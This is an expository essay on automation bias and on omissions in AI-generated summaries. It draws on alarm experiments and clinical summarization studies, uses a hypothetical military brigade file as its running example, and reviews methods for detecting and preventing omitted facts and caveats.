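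The same calculation makes the students in the flight simulator look less careless. The trials lasted 4,000 seconds, and a gauge stayed in the red zone for ten, so a student had to check the instruments about every ten seconds to be sure of catching every event. That would have meant 400 checks for six unannounced events, or about 67 for each one. Missing an event had no serious consequences, so a student could reasonably have decided that checking this often was not worth the effort.

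Radiologists can have similar reasons. Alberdi and colleagues point out that a screening programme can recall only a limited number of patients. If a tool leads readers to recall more patients because of areas it marks, they may have to recall fewer because of unmarked areas to stay within that limit. They might then miss a few cancers that they would have found without the tool, but find more cancers overall.

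The flight simulator results fit this defence poorly. Students without the aid monitored the same gauges while following the same target, and they missed only 3% of the six events. If the aided students had been saving attention for the target, they should have followed it more accurately than the unaided students, but the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly. The aided students also reported putting in as much effort. The aid did help them respond correctly to the events it announced.

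*Dual-Task Performance Consequences* cites research in which people continued to depend on aids that were less than about 75% reliable, even when they would have done better to ignore them. Sensible sampling cannot explain this unless the people had no way of knowing how unreliable the aid was.

The sampling argument is convincing when a good aid makes a rare miss, but much less so when people can easily check and have good reason to. A single missed event cannot show whether a person sampled sensibly or never looked, since either could lead to a miss. The experiments with students establish that the aid made people more likely to miss the events it failed to flag, but they do not settle how much of the 41% was bias, because the researchers set no penalty for checking or for missing an event.

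Even sensible reliance on an automated aid can harm particular people. Alberdi and colleagues note that a medical aid could reduce the risk for the average patient while increasing it for patients of a certain age or ethnic group, if it tends to miss their illness.

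## How a summary's omission differs from a missed alarm

An alarm can mislead a commander by failing to sound when launchers leave a garrison, and a summary can do so by leaving out launchers that are still in their shelters. In both cases, a person could still find what the machine failed to report.

| | Garrison alarm | Summary of the brigade file |
|---|---|---|
| What matters | Launchers drive out | Six launchers are still in their shelters |
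| The machine's failure | No alert (aid miss) | No mention of the launchers (summary omission) |
| The person's failure | The officer does not look at the images (operator omission error) | The reader does not recover the fact |
| Result | Nobody reports the departure | The commander decides without the fact |

### Two chances to catch a fact

A fact is lost to the decision only if both the machine and the person fail:

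> P(fact lost) = P(summary omits it) × P(reader does not recover it, given the omission)

Suppose a model omits the launchers from 30% of its summaries of the brigade file. That figure and the recovery rates below are invented, but they illustrate how much recovery depends on who reads the summary.

| Reader | Does not recover the launchers | Launchers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Commander who has only the brief | 100% | 30% |
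| Commander who sometimes asks staff for contrary evidence | 80% | 24% |
| Analyst who checks the brief against the file | 50% | 15% |
| Analyst who has already read all forty reports | 10% | 3% |

The commander in the first row did not make an operator omission error, because the commander had only the brief to look at. Whoever decided to send the brief without the file set the second factor to 100%.

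For comparison, the garrison alarm missed two of 20 departures, or 10%. If the duty officer overlooked those missed departures as often as the aided students in the flight simulator overlooked unannounced events (41%), about 4% of all departures would go unnoticed.

The rate at which readers fail to recover omitted facts has to be measured on facts the summary omitted, not on facts in general. Suppose half the important facts are easy to notice. The model omits 10% of them, and readers fail to recover 20% of those omitted. The other half are easy to overlook, so the model omits 50% and readers recover none. The true loss is 26%, the average of 2% and 50%. Multiplying the average omission rate (30%) by the average non-recovery rate (60%) gives only 18%. This underestimate would matter in practice if models and readers both tend to treat a note about a source's access as boilerplate.

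### Differences between the two failures

The designer of an alarm decides beforehand what it should detect, so its users know what it should mean when the alarm doesn't sound. When a summary doesn't mention something, its readers can't tell why from the summary alone. If a brief does not mention satellite imagery, the file may contain none, the images may show nothing of interest, or the model may have passed over them.

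Even deciding which facts matter is difficult. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), two models graded how serious it would be to lose various details from a doctor's notes. Their agreement was 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With written criteria, another pair of models reached 0.66, although using different models and details may explain part of the improvement. People can agree that a gauge is in its red zone without such criteria. ICD 203 supplies some criteria for intelligence, but analysts still have to judge which contrary information is "significant".

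Checking also takes much longer. The students in the flight simulator could check their gauges at a glance. Reading the 60,000 words of the brigade file takes about four hours at 240 words a minute. If 30% of briefs lack something crucial, someone who read every file in full would spend about 14 hours for each crucial omission found. The commander asked for a brief to avoid this work. Searching the file for a word is quicker, but a commander who does not know about the launchers has little reason to search for them.

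An alarm that fails to sound also gives the officer no new statement to act on, while an incomplete summary gives the commander a fluent account of the brigade's departure. A commander who acts on that account both follows what the machine produced (compliance) and fails to look for what it left out (reliance). The closest match among the alarm experiments may be the one in which prescribing software missed a dangerous order while raising a false alert about a safe medicine.

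A missed departure may come to light when the brigade appears somewhere else, but a lost caveat is seldom discovered. Suppose reports from single sources with indirect access are correct 70% of the time. In seven cases out of ten, dropping the caveat about the source has no visible consequence. In the other three, the commander learns that the report was wrong, but will probably blame the source unless someone goes back to the file and finds the warning.

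It is therefore easier for users to learn from experience how far to trust an alarm than how far to trust a summarizer. In a June 2026 article in the CIA's journal, Pfaff recommends audit logs and after-action reviews to examine when AI-derived judgments led to mistakes. Such reviews could reveal omitted caveats, but reviews that begin only after a bad outcome will miss the seven cases in which the commander was lucky.

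An ordinary alarm either sounds or stays silent, but a summary can omit part of a fact or part of a hedge. It can also keep a fact in one place and omit it in another. Fox and colleagues found that 32% of the facts they mapped in clinical notes appeared more than once, so a note could omit an examination finding but still refer to it in the conclusion. The remaining mention might lead a careful reader to ask what the conclusion was based on, or it might make the note look complete. Fox and colleagues found no published figure for how often people notice such omissions.

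### What probably carries over from alarms

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that automation bias also occurs when people make decisions with AI, and that its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. The rates measured in cockpits therefore may not apply to summaries. The effect most likely to carry over is growing reliance on an aid that is usually right, because a reader who has checked twenty briefs and found them good has less reason to check the next one.

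A commentary in Medical Economics (2026) makes this argument about AI scribes that write up medical consultations. It cites Australian safety guidance that warns of automation bias when clinicians accept a scribe's output as "accurate and complete". It also treats editing data as evidence of reduced scrutiny: physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and signed nearly one note in seven without a change. This evidence is ambiguous because a physician who reads a good note carefully may also leave it unchanged.

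Growing reliance on summaries can do only limited damage if readers already catch few omissions. When operators overlook 41% of an alarm's misses, halving the number of misses brings no benefit if the operators then overlook 82%. A commander who has only the brief already catches no omissions, so halving them halves the loss. For the analyst who catches half of the omissions, cutting the omission rate from 30% to 10% reduces the loss from 15% to at most 10%, however careless the analyst becomes. Better summarizers should therefore reduce the loss more reliably than better alarms do, unless people stop reading the originals or use summaries for more decisions.

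Workload should matter as well, perhaps more than it does for alarms, because a check takes hours and an analyst may have several files waiting. Pfaff's warning about analysts who are short of time supports this, but it is an argument and not an experimental result. Requiring a signature may not solve the problem. Telling pilots that they would be accountable did not significantly reduce their errors, and nobody appears to have tested whether it would make analysts look for missing caveats.

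Readers of a summary may not know that they are using an automated aid. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) describes an experiment where some people saw search pages with AI summaries that emphasized either benefits or harms. Of about 2,000 participants, 387 wrongly reported whether their page had contained an AI summary. The label was in small type, and people who knew little about AI may have read the text without recognizing what it was. Military staff who request a brief from a model will know its origin, but a commander who receives the text after it has been forwarded several times may not.

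### Experiments with readers of summaries

No one seems to have published an experiment measuring how many known omissions analysts or commanders notice in model-written briefings. The nearest evidence comes from medicine.

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, had three clinicians carry out 75 reviews of medical summaries. The clinicians did some reviews unaided and others with a tool that highlighted source sentences it rated as important and probably missing from the summary. The researchers assigned the conditions at random for each clinician.

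| Condition | Omissions the clinicians found | Omissions found or highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 50.4% | – |
| With highlighting | 60.3% | 79.0% |

The highlighting did not lengthen reviews, but the clinicians apparently passed over nearly a fifth of the omissions even though the tool had marked them. They may have overlooked the highlighted sentences or disagreed that those sentences mattered. Clinicians who independently labelled omissions elsewhere in the study did not fully agree with each other.

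Three readers are too few to establish a general rate. Fox and colleagues treat the 50.4% as an optimistic upper bound on what people catch, because the clinicians had the source beside the summary. A commander who has only the brief should catch less.

Fox and colleagues also collected results from other tests. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught roughly a quarter to a third of planted omissions. In a 2026 study by Shen and colleagues, twelve radiologists caught 62% of missing words on average, with individual rates ranging from 42% to 92%. The radiologists had an easier task because they could tell from the surrounding text that words were missing.

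An intelligence brief can contain gaps like the radiologists' missing words. A commander who knows ICD 203 can see, without opening the file, that a judgment has no confidence level. But if a well-written brief left out the six launchers, nothing in it would show that they were missing.

Readers' knowledge of the subject probably matters too. The physicians in Kahl and colleagues' study often complained about missing information, so doctors do notice some omissions. *For the record*, a 2026 review of tools that turn speech into clinical notes, reports that human editing reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor who took part in a consultation can restore a missing fact from memory, which a commander cannot do for forty reports that other people wrote.

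Human editing does not always add information. JUCM, an urgent-care journal, describes a South Korean experiment in which six emergency physicians worked on 50 cases. They wrote one set of notes by hand and edited another set that a language model had drafted. Reviewers rated completeness from 1 to 5:

| Notes | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Written by physicians | 4.03 |
| Drafted by the model | 4.34 |
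| Drafted by the model and edited by physicians | 4.23 |

Editing lowered the score slightly, which suggests that the physicians removed more relevant content than they added. Some of the cuts may have been sensible, since the edited notes scored higher than the handwritten ones for usefulness as well as completeness. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a human editor will restore what a model leaves out.

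### Catching omissions and catching inventions

The physicians in Biro and colleagues' study caught planted omissions and planted factual errors at about the same rate, and missed most of both. *For the record* suggests that omissions may be harder to identify than other errors because a reviewer has to recognize what is absent. This is plausible, but the physician study, which is the most direct comparison, does not support it.

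*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) examined how well editors improve summaries under time pressure. Ten resident physicians edited summaries of 100 hospital stays without knowing whether a physician or a model had written them. They read patients' records for ten minutes, then spent three minutes editing each summary. They changed 32% of the model's text and 45% of the physicians'. Senior doctors then judged the edited model summaries more complete than the edited physician summaries, by 3 points on a 10-point comparison scale, but found more invented statements in them, a difference of about 1 point.

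The residents evidently did not remove every invention. *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries* (Subramanian and Rosner, 2025) suggests that the short review and unfamiliar patients may have made subtle errors hard to detect. The study cannot show whether the residents were better at restoring omitted details, because the senior doctors rated only the edited versions. The model's drafts may have been more complete from the start.

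The links to source notes that the hospital had added to the drafts probably help readers catch inventions more than omissions, because a reader can follow a link from a doubtful statement but not from a missing one. Readers can also spot some inventions without checking a source. Of the three commercial scribes that Fox and colleagues audited, two recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations, where no doctor could have performed one. The similar catch rates in Biro and colleagues' study may therefore not hold for readers who have only the summary.

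Machine reviewers do show a large difference. Fox and colleagues took accurate clinical notes and made copies with one fact removed, added or altered. They gave models the transcript and asked them to score each note for faithfulness and completeness. With the same instructions and the same cut-off score, two models produced these results:

| Model type | Added or altered facts caught | Omissions caught | Accurate notes wrongly flagged |
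|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 58.7% | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Gemini | 90.9% | 19.9% | 2.1% |

The GPT model flagged accurate notes slightly more often than notes with omissions, so its warnings were useless for finding missing facts. Gemini did better but still missed four omissions in five. Gemini could also do some reasoning before answering, while the GPT model could not, so differences between the models may not explain the whole gap.

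*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in a simpler task. Models reviewed lists of acceptable answers to vocabulary questions, some with wrong entries added and others with correct entries removed. Two smaller Qwen models caught 71% and 86% of the wrong entries but only 10% and 15% of the missing ones. The largest caught 38% of the missing entries, but it also proposed, on average, more than five unnecessary additions to each list that was already correct. Missing entries may be harder to catch because a reviewer has to think of them before checking whether they belong, while wrong entries are already on the page.

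If an agency replaces its human reviewer with a model that judges the summary as a whole, the second factor in the formula may therefore rise close to 100%, even while the model still catches invented claims.

### When the alternative is reading nothing

The reader of a brief always loses something compared with someone who has absorbed the whole file, but a commander with five minutes to spare would never have read the forty reports. An incomplete brief could still lead to a better decision than no brief.

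Stanford (2026) makes a similar case for hospitals in an account of its own pilot, in which an AI agent wrote discharge summaries. François Grolleau, a physician and researcher there, called the amount of information in medicine "too much for any human to process". The researchers judged the summaries safe and found lower burnout scores among staff who used the tool. Neither result shows whether the summaries helped doctors make better decisions.

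The medical evidence gives the objection reasonable support if a person would otherwise have written the brief. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, reviewers who did not know who had written each summary rated a model's one-line summaries above physicians' for accuracy and completeness. The model's performance also held up as the number of notes increased. But *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compared 292 pairs of summaries from a Dutch hospital and found the physicians' slightly more complete. Both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the model's.

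The case is less clear if the alternative is no report at all. Suppose the commander will move an air-defence unit only if the chance that the brigade has left exceeds 75%:

| What the commander reads | Estimated chance that the brigade has left | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | Wait |
| The whole file | 60% | Wait |
| A brief without the launchers or caveats | 90% | Move |

Here, reading the incomplete brief is worse than reading nothing, because it makes the commander overconfident. If the whole file had supported 90%, the same brief would have led to the right decision, and a commander who read nothing would have waited too long.

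In theory, a reader who knew how often a summarizer dropped contrary evidence could allow for it, or ignore the brief if it was too unreliable, so receiving the brief could not make their decisions worse on average. Real readers have little chance to learn those rates when omissions seldom come to light. This objection is therefore more convincing for a commander who treats a brief as partial than for one who assumes it contains everything important.

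*When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) tests part of this with financial documents. Models made decisions about companies from full texts and from compressed versions, and the researchers counted how often the decision changed. For two of the compression methods, about 21% of decisions based on earnings calls changed when Claude Haiku 4.5 made them. The study compares reading a summary with reading the source, not with reading nothing, and a changed decision is not necessarily a worse one. Human readers might respond differently.

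To settle the matter, researchers could give military staff the same decision and the same five minutes, but assign them at random to different material:

- background knowledge only
- the full file, to skim as they choose
- a brief written by a model
- a brief of the same length written by an analyst

The researchers would compare the decisions with what happened and ask participants how confident they were. Giving another group the full file and a whole day could show how much the time limit itself worsens decisions. The German soldiers' higher scores with AI support the objection, but summaries were only one of their tools, and the test measured factual answers, not decisions.

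The choice of files could determine the result. The test would exaggerate the danger of summaries if every file contained a buried fact that reversed the main conclusion, and would hide that danger if none did. Researchers would need to estimate how common such facts are in real reporting and weight the results to match. They would also need to account for the consequences of each decision. If 20 briefs in 100 led to a better decision than no reporting and five led to a worse one, the briefs would still do net harm if the average harm from a worse decision was more than four times the average benefit from a better one.

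## Methods for finding and preventing omissions

Reviewers have to start from the source to find an omission, because the summary contains no sentence to check. A long source takes hours to read, and delegating the job to a model is unreliable because models are poor at noticing missing text.

### Noticing deleted text

In *AbsenceBench* (2025), Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, then asked which lines were missing. The texts were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code, and they averaged under 3,000 tokens. The remaining lines were identical in both versions, so a short program could have solved the task. The scores below are F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of missing lines that a model listed with the share of its listed lines that were missing.

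| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.3 | 37.7 | 28.7 | 30.6 |

Added text was much easier to find than deleted text. When the researchers inserted lines from *Harry Potter* instead of deleting lines, the three models they tested scored about 99% on poems and at least 86% on code. Models were worse at finding deletions when fewer lines were missing.

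Fu and colleagues suspect that models miss deleted text because they can attend to a token but not to a gap. When they put a marker wherever they had deleted a line, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score (without reasoning) rose from 66.9 to 83.3, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2 to 62.1. This fits their explanation, but a marker also shows the model where to look, which would help whatever the cause. Someone checking a summary cannot add such markers without already knowing what is missing.

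These models are now old, and newer scores are scarce. The top score on the benchmark's own site, AbsenceBench's *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, is still 71.2. Wizwand's *Omission Detection on AbsenceBench (val)*, a page that collects results, lists an average of 81.1 from May 2026 for a method that apparently had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write code to compare the texts. Using code is a sensible way to find deleted lines, but it would not work on a summary, where nearly every sentence is reworded and most of the source is left out on purpose.

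### Asking about one fact at a time

Fox and colleagues found that models miss most omissions when they judge a clinical note as a whole. The researchers tried the obvious remedies, such as telling the judge to check for completeness, asking it eight times and having software rewrite the prompt. In one test, the judge scored a complete note and a copy with one fact removed. The best of eight designs preferred the complete note 63% of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%. For added or altered facts, the same design scored 94%.

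Listing the facts first worked better. A model extracts the important facts from the transcript without seeing the note, then answers a yes-or-no question about whether the note contains each one. Fox and colleagues also tested a single prompt that told a model to do both steps.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best overall judgment | 8.3% | 6.5% |
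| Separate steps for listing and checking | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt that lists and checks | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The single prompt cost about a tenth as much per note, but without a reasoning budget it was barely better than guessing. Neither method could reliably detect the removal of one mention of a fact that the note had stated twice. The researchers set the cut-offs for both methods after seeing the results, so the rates may slightly overstate how well the methods work.

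Even at the best of these rates, most omissions go undetected. Suppose 30 of 100 briefs lack something crucial and the single prompt performs as it did on clinical notes. It would flag 11 of those 30, along with four of the 70 good briefs. It would miss the other 19 incomplete briefs, so an unflagged brief would still have a 22% chance of lacking something crucial. Each of the 19 is an aid miss, and a commander who took the lack of a flag as a sign that nothing crucial was missing would be making the mistake that the alarm experiments measured.

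### Learning what matters from past summaries

A list of every fact in forty reports would be long, and most of the facts would not belong in a brief. OmitEHR, which Lin and colleagues published in November 2026, learns which ones do from summaries that people wrote in the past. It works in five steps:

1. A language model compares the notes from past hospital stays with the summaries that doctors wrote of them. It labels each source sentence as directly stated in the doctor's summary (2), indirectly reflected (1) or absent (0).
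2. A smaller model trains on these labels to predict whether a doctor's summary would reflect a given sentence.
3. For a new patient, the smaller model ranks every sentence in the notes.
4. A language model checks the top 100 against the new machine-written summary, using the same three labels.
5. The tool lists the sentences that the summary does not cover, starting with the highest-ranked.

In set notation:

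> O(B) = TopK(S; f_sal) ∩ { s in S : f_cov(s, B) = 0 }

*S* is the set of source sentences and *B* is the machine-written summary. The function f_sal estimates how likely a doctor would be to include a sentence's content, f_cov is the coverage label, and *K* is 100. The formula uses the earlier definition of an omission, salient but not covered, except that it ranks sentences by salience instead of labeling each one salient or not.

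The data contained 2.9 million sentences from 5,000 stays at one hospital, and labelling them cost $678. Checking a summary then took 18 to 20 seconds and cost 3 to 13 cents, about a sixth of the price of having a language model rate every sentence. The number of coverage checks stays at 100 however long the file is, which would matter for a file as long as the brigade's.

Two clinicians then reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidates from each method for 25 summaries, without knowing which method had produced them.

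| Confirmed omissions per summary | OmitEHR | Language model rates every sentence |
|---|---|---|
| At least one clinician agreed | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Both clinicians agreed | 2.8 | 0.7 |

OmitEHR's advantage came from the lower-ranked candidates. The two methods were about equally good on the top candidate. Clinicians who rejected a candidate usually did so because it was not important enough.

The review measured how many of the candidates were real omissions. It did not measure how many omissions the tool missed, which would have required reading about 580 sentences per patient. The tool can only find an omission among its top 100 sentences, and on average these included 52% of the sentences that the doctors' summaries reflected. Part of the shortfall arose because more than a third of all sentences counted as reflected, too many to fit in the top 100. A version trained only on directly stated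 sentences placed 79% of those sentences in its top 100.

The labels are also not very reliable. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the labelling model agreed with two clinicians at 0.45 and 0.41, while the clinicians agreed with each other at 0.65. When Lin and colleagues used the clinicians' labels on 300 sentences as the standard, OmitEHR no longer ranked sentences better than a language model did, although the sample was too small to show that the two were equal. The blinded review is therefore much better evidence for the tool than its ranking scores are.

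A more basic problem is that past summaries may themselves omit important information. A detector for intelligence would train on old files and the assessments that analysts wrote from them. If those analysts tended to leave out dissents, as the 2002 white paper on Iraq left out the Air Force footnote, the detector would learn to rank dissents low and would never check whether a new summary contained them. An agency could guard against this by checking the sentences that ICD 203 makes important, such as those on source access, confidence and dissent, whatever their rank.

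### Changing a fact in the source

COVERAGE-TRACE (Karkehabadi and colleagues, also November 2026) checks whether a summary omits a fact by changing that fact in the source. A language model calculates how probable the existing summary is before and after the change. The probability should fall if the summary mentions the fact, but change little if the summary omits it.

For example, a tester could change "six" to "two" in report 20's phrase "six of the brigade's eighteen launchers". A summary that mentions six launchers would then match the report poorly, while one that never mentions launchers would match it about as well as before.

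The method uses the average log-probability of the summary's tokens:

> ℓ(S | X) = (1/T) × Σ log p(sₜ | X, s₁ … sₜ₋₁)
>
> Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)

*S* is a summary of *T* tokens, *X* is the source, and *X′* is the source with one fact changed. A large Δ suggests that the summary covers the fact, and a Δ near zero suggests an omission. Averaging Δ over up to three replacements makes the result depend less on the choice of replacement.

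The test used 80 pairs of meeting summaries. One summary in each pair contained a chosen fact, and the other was the same except that it left the fact out or made it vague. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen summary with the omission gets a higher omission score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Four small open-weight models scored 0.76 to 0.83, while the best method that only read the text scored 0.64. With replacements meant for a different fact, the score fell to about 0.54, so the method was responding to the right part of the source.

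The method also responded to wording. Replacing a phrase with a synonym can change a summary's probability without changing the fact. After Karkehabadi and colleagues subtracted the effect of such paraphrases, the AUROC was 0.59 to 0.62. The comparable version, which uses a single replacement, had scored 0.71 to 0.78 before the adjustment. Much of the apparent success therefore came from shared wording, so the method might flag a summary that correctly says "a third of the launchers" as omitting "six of eighteen".

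The method would need further work before an agency could use it on a long file. Someone has to choose the facts to test, although a checklist of caveats would supply some. In the test, the models read only 3,500 characters of each source, roughly a hundredth of the brigade file, and changing one number in 60,000 words might have no measurable effect. Most intelligence caveats are qualifications, and with one model and single replacements, the AUROC was lower for qualifications (0.77) than for quantities (0.89).

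### Setting the threshold for a warning

Every detector needs a cut-off low enough to catch omissions but high enough to avoid sending the reviewer too many sentences. In CARE, Bedi and colleagues set the cut-offs statistically rather than relying on a developer's guess.

A model gives each source sentence one score for importance and another for how likely the summary is to lack it. The reviewer sees the sentence if both scores reach their thresholds. To choose the thresholds, the researchers use documents in which someone has already labelled the omissions, and calculate a loss for each document:

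> Loss = omissions not shown to the reviewer ÷ all omissions

The procedure starts with thresholds so low that the reviewer sees everything. It then raises them in a fixed order, testing each time whether the average loss on similar documents would stay below a target, such as 15%. It stops at the first failure and uses the passing setting that gives the reviewer the least to read. This provides 95% confidence that the average loss is within the target.

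The procedure needs at least 19 labelled documents for that target. If the true average loss were 15%, the chance of seeing no loss at all in *n* documents could be as high as 0.85ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at 19:

> 0.85¹⁹ ≈ 0.046

Developers cannot adjust one threshold after calibration to save the reviewer time. Bedi and colleagues calibrated the importance threshold, then added a coverage threshold without recalibrating, and the loss rose to between 19% and 50%.

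The guarantee held on average in all five collections, but it would add to reviewers' reading time. They would have to read 26% of the source sentences for short X-ray reports, and 62% to 72% for hospital records and biomedical articles. At the higher rates, a reviewer of the brigade file would still have to read about 37,000 to 43,000 words.

Serious omissions can also remain when the average loss is low. In the long documents, at least one omission stayed hidden in 56% to 94% of cases, and the loss formula treats the omission of the launchers like any other. The guarantee also depends on the quality of the omission labels, which came from GPT-5. Measured against one clinician's labels for a set of consultation notes, the loss was 21%, well over the target.

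The clinician trial of CARE is somewhat reassuring about over-reliance. The tool flagged 57% of the omissions, and the clinicians found another 22% themselves. That 22% is about half of what the tool missed, and the clinicians also found about half of the omissions when they worked without the tool. In the alarm experiments, by contrast, people with an aid did much worse on the events it missed. However, the three clinicians in the CARE trial were co-authors of the study and knew that their task was to look for omissions. A busy analyst might search less carefully once the flags are on the screen.

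### What each safeguard costs to read

Agencies can also change how they make summaries so that fewer omissions occur or the remaining ones are easier to see. Rewording the prompt adds no work for readers but is unreliable. Asking models to preserve certainty helped, asking them to avoid inaccuracies mostly backfired, and telling them to focus on the middle of the input had mixed results.

Most other safeguards give someone more to read. The table estimates the extra reading for the brigade file, assuming a reading speed of 240 words a minute. The lengths are also assumptions, except for CARE's range, which applies the rates from its long documents.

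| Material | Words | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| The brief alone | 200 | 50 seconds |
| Six caveats quoted in a separate field | 100 | 25 seconds |
| A second brief from a reordered file | 200 | 50 seconds |
| Ten candidate omissions from a detector | 250 | 1 minute |
| Titles of 35 unused reports | 350 | 1½ minutes |
| A 40-word summary of each report | 1,600 | 7 minutes |
| Sentences that CARE might show a reviewer | 37,000–43,000 | 2½–3 hours |
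| The whole file | 60,000 | 4 hours |

The times do not include looking anything up. A reviewer puzzled by a candidate omission has to open the report, which could easily take longer than reading the list.

### Caveats in a separate field

A summarizer that rewrites a caveat can weaken it, so one option is to copy caveats word for word into their own field:

> The brigade has likely left its garrison. There are three caveats: "a single source with indirect access" (report 1), "six of the brigade's eighteen launchers still in their shelters" (report 20), and "we have low confidence in this judgment" (assessment).

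A simple program can confirm that each quotation appears in the cited report. Copying would also be consistent with ODNI's rule that analysts take their description of a source from the source document.

Storing caveats in a separate field might protect them by keeping them out of later rewriting. The closest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, whose agents kept far more of their users' instructions when the researchers stored them separately from the summary.

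The model still has to choose which caveats to copy, and it could miss the one that matters. If reports had labelled fields for access, confidence and dissent, ordinary software could copy all of them without a model. But at 20 words per report, copying the fields from 40 reports would add 800 words to a 200-word brief, and readers would soon want the caveats summarized too.

### A summary of each report

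Writing one short summary per report ensures that no report is left out entirely and that its position in the file no longer matters. The evidence for this approach is mixed. Processing documents in pieces made Wan and colleagues' merged summaries less faithful, but selecting sentences from every article may have helped Huang and colleagues' models cover rare answers.

A model that reads only report 20 might dismiss the launchers as routine. To prevent this, the prompt could include the claim being checked: "Another report states that the brigade left on 11 March. Does this report contain anything that counts against that?" This replaces an open request with a closed question, which helped in Fox and colleagues' tests. However, someone must already know the main claim, and seven minutes of reading may be acceptable to an analyst but not to the commander.

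### Different orders, different summaries

Reordering the input documents can help a model find a fact. Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested one way to do this in *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting*. Their method measures how much attention a model gives each document as it begins to answer a question, then moves the most-attended documents to the end. Each input had about 28,000 tokens, and only one of its documents contained the answer.

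| Model | Original order | After one sort | After five sorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-32K-Instruct | 73% | 95% | 96% |
| YaRN-Llama-2-7b-64k | 36% | 47% | 71% |

An automated research system ran this study and wrote most of the paper. Both models derive from one released in 2023, and current models would probably gain less because they have less position bias to correct. The method also relies on the question to draw the model's attention to the right document, which "Summarize these reports" doesn't do. If report 20 received little attention, sorting would move it further from the end and might make the model more likely to omit it.

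How much an analyst gains by comparing summaries of the same reports in two different orders depends on why facts go missing. Suppose each summary omits an important fact 30% of the time. If the omissions are independent, both summaries will omit it only 9% of the time. But suppose a quarter of important facts never get into any summary because the model rates them as minor, and chance or position causes the remaining omissions. Both summaries will then omit a fact about 25% of the time, so the second summary will recover few of the facts missing from the first.

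An agency could find out which case applies by having the model summarize the same files several times and counting the facts that appear in none of the briefs. A program could highlight the differences between two briefs, so the reader would not need to compare them line by line.

### A list of unused reports

If every sentence in a brief cites its reports, a program can list the reports that the brief does not cite. The list takes almost no effort to produce, and a title such as "Imagery of garrison, 12 March" might prompt an analyst to open the report. None of the experiments on omissions described so far measured whether readers open uncited reports when shown such a list.

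Listing the unused reports would probably bring only modest benefits, for two reasons. First, a 200-word brief on forty reports will leave most of them unused, so the list will always be long and readers may learn to skip it. Ranking the unused reports, as OmitEHR ranks sentences, would help. Second, if a brief cited report 20 only for the weather, that report would drop off the list, and the reader would have less reason than before to look for the launchers.

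### Spot checks by analysts

Spot checks are better for estimating how often a summarizer leaves things out than for protecting a particular decision from an omission. Suppose an agency produces 100 briefs a week from files like the brigade's, and 30 of them lack something crucial. Analysts who check five at random will spend about 20 hours reading. If they notice half of the omissions, as the unaided clinicians did, they will find on average fewer than one of the 30 incomplete briefs each week.

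After ten weeks, the 50 checks would give a rough estimate of the omission rate, but the estimate would be too low. Analysts who notice half of the omissions would report a rate of about 15% when the true rate was 30%. Reviewers also differ. In the CARE trial, the three clinicians working unaided found 70%, 63% and 20% of the omissions, so a summarizer could appear to improve only because a less observant person took over the checks. To correct for this, an agency could remove known facts from some of the briefs and record how many of the removals each reviewer notices.

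The standard that reviewers apply can matter even more. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, had models review possible errors in notes from three commercial AI scribes. One model upheld 9.3% of the alleged errors when told to reject any that it could defensibly reject, and 79.0% of the same alleged errors when given a lenient instruction. Depending on the standard and the model, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained at least one error.

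Human reviewers may be less sensitive to their instructions, but they are still affected by them. The strict review rejected nine alleged errors that it had rated important, and a physician who looked at them considered all nine genuine. An agency that wants to compare summaries from different months or different models therefore needs to write down what counts as an omission before anyone starts checking, and keep to that definition.
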